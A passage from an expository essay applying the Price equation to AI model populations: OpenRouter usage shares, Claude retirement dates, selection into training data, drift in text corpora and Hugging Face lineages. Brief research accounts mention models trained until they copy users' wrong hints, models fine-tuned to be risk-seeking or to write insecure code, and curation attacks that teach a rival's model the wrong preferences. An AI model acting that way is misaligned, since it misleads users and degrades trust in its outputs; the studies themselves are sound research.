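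Missing traffic distorts the measurement most when it depends on the trait under study. Small models, which the study defines as those with fewer than 15 billion parameters, lost share on OpenRouter during the year. But they are the easiest models to run on one's own computer, so their total use may have grown, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, also questions the apparent decline. If a company moves a small model from OpenRouter to its own server, the model's tokens disappear from the data, and the loss appears in the Price equation as selection against small size. Field biologists have the same problem when a marked animal disappears and they can't tell whether it died or moved away.

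Because the records contain no text, an analyst has to get the trait from another source. Some traits, such as price and size, are public. In the study, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use across models. This result doesn't measure selection, because it relates price to the amount of use rather than to growth in use, and a cheap model might have a large share that is no longer growing. To estimate selection on price, an analyst would compare each model's price at the first census with its ratio of shares.

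Measuring a behavioural trait such as sharing would require running each model as an agent under standard instructions and recording how often it posts its findings. The score would describe the model under those instructions, but not the thousands of differently configured agents that generate its traffic. OpenRouter classifies about 0.25% of prompts by topic, using prompts from users who agreed to it, but these labels describe what users ask for rather than a trait of the model.

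### Tokens, requests, users and running copies

A deployment share can be a share of running copies or of other quantities. Those other quantities can all grow without any increase in the number of agents.

| Quantity | What can raise it without more agents |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Longer prompts, more written reasoning, or a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces |
| Requests | Agents that split each task into more steps |
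| Users | More people using the same agents |
| Spending | A higher price |
| Running copies | Nothing, although idle copies count as much as busy ones |

These differences are large. The average OpenRouter request grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, and programming was a major cause of the increase. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 input tokens. A model that becomes popular with programmers can therefore gain a large share of tokens with few additional requests.

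Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports a total of 188 trillion tokens for the week ending October 25, 2026. The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens in a week at about that time, or nearly 7% of that total. Yet all of MiniMax's models together received only 2.0% of requests. OpenRouter warns of its token and request charts that "none of them measures users or spend".

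Spending gives yet another ranking. 刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money spent on writing software through OpenRouter in November, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 received 5.2%. In one week of that month, the DeepSeek model processed 31% of all the platform's tokens. Analysts could therefore reach different conclusions about which traits were spreading, depending on whether they measured fitness by spending or by tokens.

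Token counts are not fully comparable between models, because OpenRouter takes them from each provider's own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces more tokens from the same text gives its model too much weight in the population's averages. It doesn't change the model's growth factor, because the effect is the same at both censuses. But a lineage's growth factor is wrong if a successor uses a different tokenizer. If the successor's tokenizer cuts the same text into 30% more tokens, the lineage's measured fitness rises by 30% without any additional work.

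The right measure depends on what the analyst counts as a member. If members are running copies, only a count of running copies measures their fitness. To find which models handle the most text, the analyst can treat each token's worth of activity as a member and each model as a type, but must then count tokens in the first census too.

### What happens when the two censuses use different units

Suppose that in the eight-agent log each sharer uses two million tokens a month, each non-sharer uses one million, and each copy uses as many as the agent it was copied from. The analyst has a list of this month's eight agents and a bill for next month's tokens, and calculates fitness by dividing next month's tokens by this month's number of agents.

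Each of team A's sharers now has a fitness of 6, because each has three copies that use two million tokens apiece. Team A's non-sharer has a fitness of 4, and every member of team B has 2. Mean fitness is 30/8 = 3.75. The team averages are W = 5.5 for A and 2 for B, so the covariance across teams is 0.4375 and the between-group term is 0.4375/3.75 = +0.117. The covariance is 18/4 − 5.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 within team A and 2/4 − 2 × 0.25 = 0 within team B. These average 0.1875, so the within-group term is 0.1875/3.75 = +0.05.

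| First census | Second census | Between-group | Within-group | Apparent change in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Agents | +0.075 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Tokens | Tokens | +0.069 | −0.069 | 0 |
| Agents | Tokens | +0.117 | +0.05 | +0.167 |

Sharers account for half the agents and two-thirds of the tokens at both censuses. The mixed calculation subtracts their share of agents from their share of tokens and treats the difference as selection. It also reverses the sign of the within-group term, so sharing appears to help agents multiply within their own teams when it is associated with fewer copies.

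The token row uses the same growth factors as the first row (3, 4, 1 and 2) but weights each agent by the tokens it used in the first month. This changes the two terms slightly but not their signs. The mixed figures would be correct if every agent had used one million tokens in the first month and sharers had doubled their use since then, as in the earlier example with quanta of compute. The analyst needs token counts from both months to tell the two situations apart.

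The Price equation balances in all three rows, so adding up the terms won't reveal the error. A better check is to use the first census as both the start and the end, with the same units as in the real calculation. Nothing has changed, so every term should be zero. In this check, the mixed calculation would give sharers a fitness of 2 and non-sharers a fitness of 1, so the selection term would be 8/12 − 1/2 = +0.167, which is the entire apparent change.

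The same mistake is easy to make with public data. OpenRouter's page shows tokens by model and requests by developer. If an analyst used MiniMax's share of requests for the first census and its share of tokens for the second, they would calculate a relative fitness of more than 3, even if MiniMax's traffic had stayed the same.

### How long models stay in service

Measuring fitness by survival avoids the choice between counting tokens and counting requests. A model that leaves no descendants has a fitness of 1 if it is still in service at the second census and 0 if it isn't. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates on which the company retires its Claude models. Once a model is retired, requests to it through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, fail. Most of the older models have a date in their full names, usually within a few weeks of release. The table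 uses that date as the start of each model's life.

| Model | Date in name | Retirement | Days in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 774 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 676 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | February 29, 2024 | July 21, 2025 | 508 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | June 20, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 495 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 22, 2024 | February 19, 2026 | 485 |
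| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | October 22, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 371 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 397 each |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 (planned) | 447 |

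The six models from 2024 had lifetimes of 371 to 774 days, while the six from 2025 had lifetimes of only 365 to 447 days. Claude Haiku 4.5, also from 2025, isn't in the table because it is still active. Leaving out active models makes the average lifetime look shorter than it is.

If lifetimes hardly vary, they can't covary much with anything. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

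|Cov(w, z)/w̄| ≤ (SD(w)/w̄) × SD(z)

With lifetime as the fitness proxy, the six 2025 models in the table have a mean of 400 days and a standard deviation of 30 days, so SD(w)/w̄ is 0.075. A yes-or-no trait found in half the models has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the selection term for any such trait is at most about 0.04. For the 2024 models, the limit is about 0.12.

For current models, Anthropic gives a date before which it doesn't expect to retire them, about a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out on November 9, 2026, and isn't expected to be retired before November 9, 2027. Anthropic also gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On these terms, the sixteen models that were active early in December 2026 will all still be in service at the end of January 2027. Only two others, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, could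 be gone by then, because Anthropic has already marked them for retirement. An analyst who compared the models in service at the start and end of those two months would therefore learn almost nothing about which traits help a model survive.

Over several years, more models disappear, but mostly in order of age. Any trait that has changed steadily from one release to the next, such as coding ability, will then covary with survival even if it has no effect on how long a model lasts. For such cases, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* proposes sorting members into classes that differ for reasons other than the trait, such as age, and measuring selection within each class. In the table, three pairs of models have the same starting date. Opus 3 outlasted Sonnet 3 by 168 days, Haiku 3.5 outlasted the October version of Sonnet 3.5 by 114 days, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 left on the same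 day. Three pairs are far too few to estimate selection on any trait.

Models retired together are not separate observations either. Anthropic retired seven Claude 1 and Claude Instant models on November 6, 2024, so one decision accounts for all seven retirements.

A model can also stay in use after its retirement date. Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Claude services on Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users of its chat application can still use Opus 3 and developers can request API access. After January 5, 2026, Opus 3 therefore has a survival of 0 in a census of generally available API models and 1 in a census of models that people can use.

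### Preserved weights and dormant seeds

A census of saved checkpoints would show no variation in survival. Anthropic commits in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It still withdraws models from service because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. If it keeps its commitment, every released Claude model will appear in every census of weight files, so survival will not covary with any trait.

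Preserved weights with no users and no descendants are like dormant seeds, which are alive but add to later generations only if they germinate. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again at some point, so its preserved checkpoints have some chance of returning to service. Their fitness is therefore above zero but below that of models in daily use.

Gardner weights an organism's offspring by their expected long-term contribution, which biologists call reproductive value. Two offspring with the same trait can differ in value because of age or condition, and so can two models in service. On December 5, 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had 48 days left before its planned retirement, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 had at least 339. If value were proportional to remaining time in service, Fable 5.2 would count for about seven times as much.

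Suppose the four copies of team A's non-sharer are paused at the second census of the eight-agent log. Their files are still on disk, and each paused copy is worth a fraction v of a running one. Sharers then make up 10/(16 + 4v) of the population by value. If v is 1, the sharing rate is still 0.5 and the selection term is zero. If v is 0, the rate is 0.625 and the selection term is +0.125. If operators usually restart a quarter of paused copies, and a restarted copy contributes as much as any other, v is 0.25 and the selection term is +0.088.

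The analyst should estimate v from all paused agents, whether or not they share. Gardner calculates the value of each class as if the trait had no effect, because otherwise the weights would already include part of the selection they are meant to help measure. If operators restart sharers more often than non-sharers, that difference should appear as selection in a later interval, when some of the paused copies are restarted.

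Gardner also applies reproductive value to cancer. A tumour's cells multiply quickly inside the body, but their line normally ends when the body dies, so they have no reproductive value. A model can be in a similar position if it runs in millions of copies for a year and is then retired without anyone having trained a successor from it. Its peak deployment share would be a poor guide to its long-term fitness. A retired model that had few users could have higher long-term fitness if developers had built later models from its weights or trained them on its outputs.

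## Selection into training data as a measure of fitness

Developers often train new models on texts that earlier models wrote, so a model can influence its successors through its outputs even after it goes out of service. To measure this influence, an analyst can treat outputs as the members of the population. An output then has high fitness if training makes the model more likely to produce it.

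### Fitness as a ratio of probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat each pair of a prompt and a response as a member and define its fitness as

w = probability after the update / probability before the update

This is the same ratio of shares that gives relative fitness in usage data. Its average, w̄, is again 1, so the Price equation simplifies to Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz). *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law* (Frank, 2025) defines relative fitness the same way for learning algorithms in general.

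The average is 1 only if the old model could have produced every response that the new one can. Otherwise, some new responses have no ancestors. Common sampling settings that rule out unlikely words could cause this problem, so Soubki and colleagues turned them off.

If the members of the population are outputs, every update separates one census of the population from the next, even within a training run that Dalla Riva would count as the development of a single model.

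Suppose a model ends a task with one of four responses. An update rewards correct answers whether or not the model posts them for its teammates.

| Response | z | Probability before | Probability after | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, posted | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Correct answer, not posted | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answer, posted | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, not posted | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

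The average of wz is 0.40 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.65. Subtracting the original sharing rate of 0.5 gives a selection term of +0.15. Correct answers became 1.5 times as likely whether or not the model posted them, so the update did not favour sharing itself. Sharing spread because the model posted most of its correct answers and few of its wrong ones.

A trait that the reward does not target can become more or less common because of the outputs in which it appears. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears. The researchers reproduced the effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, in which reward depended only on a response's hidden quality. A trait that did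 not affect reward became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative.

If an analyst treats prompts as groups, all of this selection is within groups. The probabilities of the responses to any one prompt add up to 1 before and after the update, so every prompt has an average fitness of 1 and the between-group term is zero. The term was also zero for the teams that each had computing power for ten copies. In deployment, the mix of prompts can also change, so a response can become more common just because users ask the question more often. A fixed set of test prompts keeps this effect out of the estimate.

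### Traits in the text and traits inside the model

The transmission term is zero for any trait that an analyst reads from the text alone. For example, a given response either contains a message to teammates or does not, regardless of which checkpoint produced it, so Δz is zero for every member.

Researchers can also score a response by the activity it causes inside the model, known as activations. The same text can then score differently after an update, because the network that processes it has changed. Δz is no longer zero, and the transmission term returns. This term can be hard to interpret, because if the new checkpoint represents a concept by a different pattern of activity, a detector built for the old pattern will register a decline even though the concept is still there.

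Soubki and colleagues tested their estimate on a text trait by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint from a user, such as a guess that the answer was B. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

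The trait was how strongly a user's wrong hint influenced the model's answer. For each of 512 test questions, the researchers compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it with how often it chose that same answer when the user suggested a different wrong one. The average difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

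Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, hints had almost no influence by the end of training. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying helps only if hints are right more often than that. Copying a correct hint directly earned the reward, so hint-following is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the foxes' ears.

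The researchers estimated the selection term at each of 100 updates. They sampled 1,024 responses from the old checkpoint to each version of the test prompts, divided each response's probability under the new checkpoint by its probability under the old one, and took the covariance of this ratio with the trait score. In every condition, the sum of these estimates, averaged over three runs, differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.033.

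The other experiment tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on mathematical word problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler components. Ten correlated with correct answers, positively or negatively, and five did not. Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one in which they measured the features, so a given text's feature scores never changed and the transmission term was zero. For the ten correlated features, the predicted and measured changes from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of 0.98. The slope was 1.02, so the predictions were also about the right size.

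When the researchers repeated the experiment and trained every layer, the selection and transmission terms sometimes had opposite signs. The average level of one feature fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates. Its selection term was about +0.10, because training favoured responses in which the feature was strongly active. Its transmission term was about −0.15, because the same texts activated the feature less in the new checkpoint. An analyst who tracked only the average would have concluded that training selected against the feature.

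That interval of three updates was almost too long for the method, because a few responses had such large probability ratios (w) that they dominated the estimate. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of responses when all the ratios are the same. It was only 6 to 12 for samples of 512 responses, whereas it never fell below 369 between successive checkpoints in the version with frozen layers. Soubki and colleagues therefore scored new responses from both checkpoints directly and found the same two signs in all three runs.

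### Accounting and forecasting

The close agreement in these experiments shows that roughly 500 to 1,000 sampled responses per update can be enough to estimate the terms of the Price equation. It does not confirm the equation itself, which is true by definition.

The calculation also requires the new checkpoint's probabilities, which don't exist until the update is over, so Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for changes that have already happened. Forecasting requires a substitute for w that is available before the update.

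Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use the reward as that substitute. A small training step multiplies a response's probability by roughly exp(η(r − r̄)), where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for the same prompt and η is the size of the step. When η is small, w is about 1 + η(r − r̄), so

Δz̄ ≈ η Cov(r, z)

An analyst can compute this covariance from the current model's responses before any training.

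Wang and colleagues tested the idea on edits to a reward model, a model that scores responses in place of human judges. The edits changed how much it rewarded features such as headings and lists. They computed the covariance of each feature with the change in reward, and fixed their forecasts before starting 54 training runs. Under two of the eight edits, responses grew until many reached the length limit, so the main analysis excludes those edits. For the other six, the forecasts explained 82% of the standardized change in formatting and length after 200 steps.

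Forecasts of quality became inaccurate sooner. Wang and colleagues also ranked the six edits by how much they predicted each would widen the gap between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual one over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200, when the order was nearly reversed.

This is probably because the covariance changes as the model changes. In a later test, the researchers reduced the reward for formatting and measured the covariance again at step 400. It had doubled in runs that kept the model close to its starting point and had changed sign in runs that let the model move further. Some forecasts stayed accurate for longer. When the researchers replaced the reward model with better-trained ones, the forecast ranking still held at step 200.

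### A judge that picks the next training answers

In some training loops, a model writes several answers, a judge picks the best ones, and the model trains on them. Each candidate answer has a fitness of 1 if the judge keeps it and 0 if not. The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, equals the average trait value of the kept answers minus the average trait value of all the candidates. Animal and plant breeders call this difference the selection differential.

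Value dynamics is the study of how a model's values change when AI generates and selects its training data. Experiments on value dynamics measured selection differentials in such loops. The experimenter fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to be risk-seeking or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on them. For the risk-seeking models, the value measured was the share of answers to separate test prompts that chose a risky gamble. For the others, it was the insecurity of the coding habits they described themselves as having, on a scale from 0 to 1.

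Multiplying spread by agreement gives a forecast of the selection differential. Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' value scores for a prompt, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. If the spread is 0.4 and the agreement is 0.5, the kept answers should score 0.2 higher on average than the full set of candidates. Across 367 rounds, the forecast explained 80% of the variation in the actual differentials (R² = 0.80).

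The formula works without another factor because the judge kept two of six answers. In six random draws from a normal distribution, the top two average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the factor is close to 1. If the judge kept only the best answer, the factor would be 1.27, and if it kept three, 0.70. An analyst who applies the formula to a stricter or looser filter has to include this factor.

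The experimenter predicted that training would move the model's value all the way to the average of the kept answers. Breeders multiply the selection differential by heritability, the fraction of it that offspring inherit, so this rule assumes a heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, its average error in predicting the next round's value was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change.

The experimenter also forecast whole runs by measuring spread, agreement and the mix of candidates in the first round and assuming they stayed fixed. The average error in the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat, because many of the judges had a clear preference that was likely to move the value.

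Most of the remaining error came from drift in agreement. A judge's agreement with a value depends on which answers it compares, and training changes those answers. Suppose a judge favors clear arguments, and the risky answers happen to be the clearest in the first round. Agreement is positive, so the model learns to take risks, but it also learns to argue clearly. Once its cautious answers are just as clear, the judge no longer prefers the risky ones, and agreement falls to zero. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seeds, drift raised the value in some runs and lowered it in others, so no forecast that held agreement fixed could have predicted both. The reversal in Wang and colleagues' ranking probably has a similar cause.

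Spread also changes. If all six candidates choose the gamble, spread is zero and the judge has no difference to select on. In one run, the candidates had become nearly identical, so the experimenter added answers from the original model, which restored the spread and let the value move again. In another run, the value had climbed close to the top of the scale, and a judge that always preferred the least risky answer set agreement to −1 and reversed the climb. Each intervention was tried only once, and all the loops were short.

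When the judges are people, their preferences can change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes respond to the outputs they see. If the model retrains only on outputs that users select, any item with a slight advantage under current preferences eventually dominates. For example, if an item starts at 1% of outputs and each round raises its odds by 10%, it will make up more than half of all outputs after 50 rounds and over 99% after 100. A preference too weak to notice in one round's log can therefore determine which item dominates, if the preference lasts.

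### Texts by many agents in one corpus

Agents also publish texts that anyone may collect for training, such as code, reports and forum posts. No single judge compares these texts, and each one competes with texts by other agents and by people. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) studies this situation with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting what followed the same few words earlier in the corpus. These models are far simpler than current language models, but Riis can calculate their long-run behaviour exactly.

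Texts can disappear from such a corpus without any selection against them. In Riis's basic loop, a model learns from a corpus, writes a new corpus of the same size, and then learns from that one. A word with frequency p is missing from a new corpus of M independently drawn words with probability (1 − p)^M. For a word that appeared once in a corpus of 100,000 words, this probability is 37%. A lost word never returns. Riis ran the loop on about four million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a version that tracked three-word sequences. After twelve rounds, 47% of the vocabulary and 21% of the three-word sequences remained.

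Biologists call this random change drift. It leaves a word's expected frequency unchanged from one round to the next. Its effect still appears in the Price equation's selection term, because words that vanished by chance have a fitness of zero and their traits will rarely match the average exactly. The selection term therefore measures differences in success, whether or not they reflect a preference for the trait.

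An analyst can separate selection from drift by comparing the selection term with the change expected from drift alone. If a share μ of texts has a trait and chance alone determines which texts the next M descend from, the share in the next round has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/M). With 10,000 texts and a trait in half of them, the standard deviation is 0.005, so a rise of 0.05 would be ten standard deviations, far too large to be drift. If many of the texts come from copies of one agent, however, M overstates the number of independent draws, and drift can be much larger.

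Riis models selection by letting texts into the corpus only if they pass a test, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker. Let p be the probability that the model writes a given word next, a the chance that a text with that word passes, and V the average chance over all the possible next words. The word's probability among accepted texts is then

q = p × a/V

The factor a/V is the word's relative fitness. If a word has a probability of 0.2 and its continuations pass the filter 60% of the time, compared with an average of 40%, its relative fitness is 1.5 and its probability in the filtered corpus is 0.3.

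Which patterns survive in the corpus over the long run depends on the standard for accepting new text. If agents publish whatever matches the statistics of the existing corpus, the corpus gradually loses every pattern longer than the models' context. Longer patterns persist if publication depends on a standard that short-range imitation cannot meet, such as the validity of a long proof. The fitness of a text therefore depends on the standard applied, regardless of who sets it.

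A filter can also have the opposite of its intended effect when several models learn from each other. Earlier research found that a single model retrained on its own outputs becomes better aligned with users' preferences if users select the outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyze two models that also train on each other's outputs. Selecting more of one model's training data changes what it writes, which changes the other model, whose outputs then enter the first model's training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can weaken the benefit of selection or even make the first model less aligned in the long run, and their experiments show the same pattern. A positive selection term at one model's filter is therefore not enough to predict how that model will change.

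### From a logged text to a changed model

A text in a log might not pass a filter, a text that passes might not be used in training, and a text used in training might not make the next model more likely to write similar text. Each step therefore needs its own records. In the table, each of the original eight agents has written 100 transcripts of its work, and only the sharers' transcripts show sharing.

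| Step | Result in the example | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | 800 transcripts, 50% with sharing | Every output with its author, prompt and time |
| Kept by a filter | 400 transcripts, 75% with sharing | The filter's decision on every candidate, with the rejected texts and any scores |
| Trained on | 200 transcripts, 60% with sharing | Which texts the training program used, how often and with what weight |
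| Changed the next model | Sharing in 40% of test answers before training and 46% after | Both checkpoints, fixed test prompts and sampling settings |

The filter favoured transcripts with sharing, whose relative fitness at that step was 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The training program then removed near-duplicates, many of which came from team A's three similar sharers. The relative fitness of transcripts with sharing at this second step was 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, so their relative fitness over the whole path from the log to the training data was 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. An analyst who had only the filter's records would have overestimated the advantage of sharing.

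Measuring the filter step requires the rejected texts. If a log contains only the texts that passed, every member has the same fitness and the covariance is zero. Public corpora usually lack the rejected texts, since an agent may try several drafts and publish only one. Measuring agreement also requires the judge's scores, because agreement is a correlation with the judge's preferences. The 367 rounds counted in the value-dynamics experiments include only those with logged judge scores.

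A record of the filter's decisions can also misrepresent what users want. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, describe attacks in which a company recruits users to make bad selections on a rival's platform, so that the rival's model learns the wrong preferences. The selection term at the filter would still be correct, because those texts did pass the filter.

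Appearing in the training data can lower a text's fitness. In the reinforcement learning that Soubki and colleagues used, the model trains on all the responses it has just written, and the update makes those with below-average rewards less likely. Counting every response in the training batch as a success would get the sign of the effect wrong for many of them. The record therefore needs to include the weight of each text in training and whether that weight is positive or negative.

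Under ideal conditions, ordinary training would pass the trait on exactly. Riis proves that a model trained to predict the next word recovers the probabilities in the filtered corpus if it can represent them. Its output reproduces those probabilities only if it samples from them. If it always picks the most likely word, a phrase with a probability of 51% can become universal and an alternative at 49% can disappear. Real training also starts from a model with existing tendencies and mixes in other data, so the new model's behaviour can differ greatly from the texts it trained on.

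In the example, the sharing rate in test answers rose from 40% to 46%, so the relevant ratio is 0.46/0.40 = 1.15. Dividing 46% by the 60% in the training data would compare test answers with transcripts.

The ratio doesn't measure how much of the change came from the choice of transcripts. To measure that, the developer would have to train a comparison model in the same way on 200 transcripts picked at random from the log. If the comparison model shared in 43% of its answers, the choice of transcripts would account for only three of the six percentage points. Wang and colleagues made such a comparison in their experiments by pairing every edited reward model with an otherwise identical one whose preferences they left unchanged. The developer should score both models' traits from their own answers, not from the training texts, because training can also pass on traits that aren't visible in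 those texts.

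## Tracing descent and measuring inheritance

To calculate the terms of the Price equation, an analyst has to establish which members descend from which, and then measure how closely descendants resemble their ancestors. Evidence of descent is often poor evidence of resemblance, and vice versa. Two models from different companies may behave alike because both companies trained on the same web pages. A fine-tuned model may behave quite differently from its starting checkpoint because the fine-tuning was meant to change its behaviour.

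*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes that the assignment of descendants to ancestors can be entirely arbitrary. A false link doesn't change the total, but it moves part of the change between the selection and transmission terms. Suppose the eight-agent log wrongly records one copy of a sharer in team A as a copy of that team's non-sharer. Only nine of the twenty copies then count as descendants of sharers, so the selection term falls from 0 to 9/20 − 1/2 = −0.05. The non-sharer appears to have a copy that shares, which adds 0.05 to the transmission term.

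### Parent-offspring regression

Biologists measure how closely offspring resemble their parents by plotting the average trait value of each parent's offspring against the parent's own value and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line, h, is a measure of heritability. It shows how much of a difference between two parents remains, on average, between their offspring, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none.

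*The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* uses a version of the Price equation, taken from Okasha, that includes this slope:

Δz̄ = h Cov(ω, z) + E(Δz) + Cov(ω, e)

Here ω is relative fitness, w/w̄, and e is the distance of a parent's offspring above or below the fitted line. The first term is the response to selection that breeders expect. The second is the average of Δz, unweighted by fitness, so it measures a shift that would happen even if all parents were equally successful. The third is positive if parents whose offspring lie above the line also have more offspring. Population geneticists usually drop the last two terms.

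In an agent log, those two terms can account for the whole change. In the copying failure described earlier, one copy of each of team A's three sharers started without the habit. The fraction of a sharer's copies with the habit is therefore 2/3 in team A and 1 in team B, which averages 0.75 over the four sharers. None of the non-sharers' copies have the habit, so h is 0.75. The first term is zero because sharing has no covariance with fitness in the whole population. The second is −1/8, or −0.125. The third is −0.025, because the failure affected the sharers with the most copies. The terms add up to −0.15, as before.

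Fine-tuning toward a goal lowers the slope. Suppose training moves every model a fraction k of the way from its current score z to a target T. The successor's score is then z + k(T − z), a straight line in z with slope 1 − k. With a target of 0.9 and k = 0.5, four models with sharing rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have successors with rates of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85.

If those four models leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 successors, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.7625. The selection term of the ordinary Price equation is +0.125, but training halves the differences between models, so only 0.0625 of that advantage remains. The other 0.2 of the rise is the average shift toward the target.

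With k = 1, every successor would score exactly 0.9 and the slope would be zero, even though each one began as a copy of its parent's weights. A low slope is therefore not evidence against descent when developers train toward a goal. A slope of 1 also doesn't show that copying is faithful, because the slope would still be 1 if every copy scored 0.1 below its original. An analyst should therefore report the average shift along with the slope.

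Measurement error also lowers the slope. If a quarter of the variance in parents' scores is error, a true slope of 1 will appear as about 0.75. Parents without descendants have no point on the plot. The analyst can place them on the line fitted to the other parents, which leaves the total unchanged because parents without descendants have zero fitness.

*The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* divides inheritance into three kinds. In vertical transmission, offspring get a trait from their parents. In induction, the environment changes the trait between parent and offspring. In acquisition, the trait comes from a source other than a parent. Fine-tuning toward a goal resembles induction, while an agent that picks up a habit from another agent's memory files has acquired it. Induction and acquisition both tend to weaken the resemblance between parents and offspring, and both can improve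 a population without selection on the trait.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest body of data on descent among AI models comes from Hugging Face, a public repository where developers share models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models there. Developers who upload a fine-tuned model can tag it with the name of the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. One IBM model had 146 derivatives over five generations, and some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

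Laufer and colleagues then measured resemblance from each model's metadata, a short text record that lists its licence, task, languages and software library. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and scored the similarity of two records from 0 to 1. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

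Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a record consists of yes-or-no entries and each child copies its parent's record with a random 10% of the entries flipped. Parent and child then differ in 10% of entries. Siblings differ more because two sets of mutations separate them instead of one. They differ wherever exactly one of them has changed, which is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of entries on average.

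The pattern reverses if the children mostly change in the same way. If 20% of entries change identically in every child and 5% of the rest change at random, a child differs from its parent in 24% of entries but from its sibling in only about 8%. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes between generations are frequent and directed, and developers' choices are the obvious explanation.

The direction of change is clearest in licences. The child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances. The researchers ordered the twenty most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. Licences with commercial or other restrictions, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, came mostly at the beginning, and permissive ones mostly toward the end. Some of these changes may violate the parent's licence.

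The transmission term can't be calculated from the mutation rate alone, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a yes-or-no trait changed in 15% of inheritances and 84% of the changes were gains, the transmission term would be 0.15 × (0.84 − 0.16), or about +0.10. If gains and losses were equally common, the term would be zero at the same mutation rate.

None of this shows that the models' behaviour changed in the same way. A developer can change the licence listed for a model without changing its weights. Similar records may also come from shared software rather than shared ancestry. About 30% of derivative models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Including the tag that names the parent in the comparison also makes siblings look more alike, because they share that tag and their parent does not have it.

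To measure how behaviour is inherited, an analyst would have to run parents and children on the same test prompts and fit the regression to their scores. Laufer and colleagues' trees could supply the parent-child pairs, but only where developers declared the relationship. The trees show two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model as founders of separate families because no tag links the two.

### Reconstructing undeclared descent

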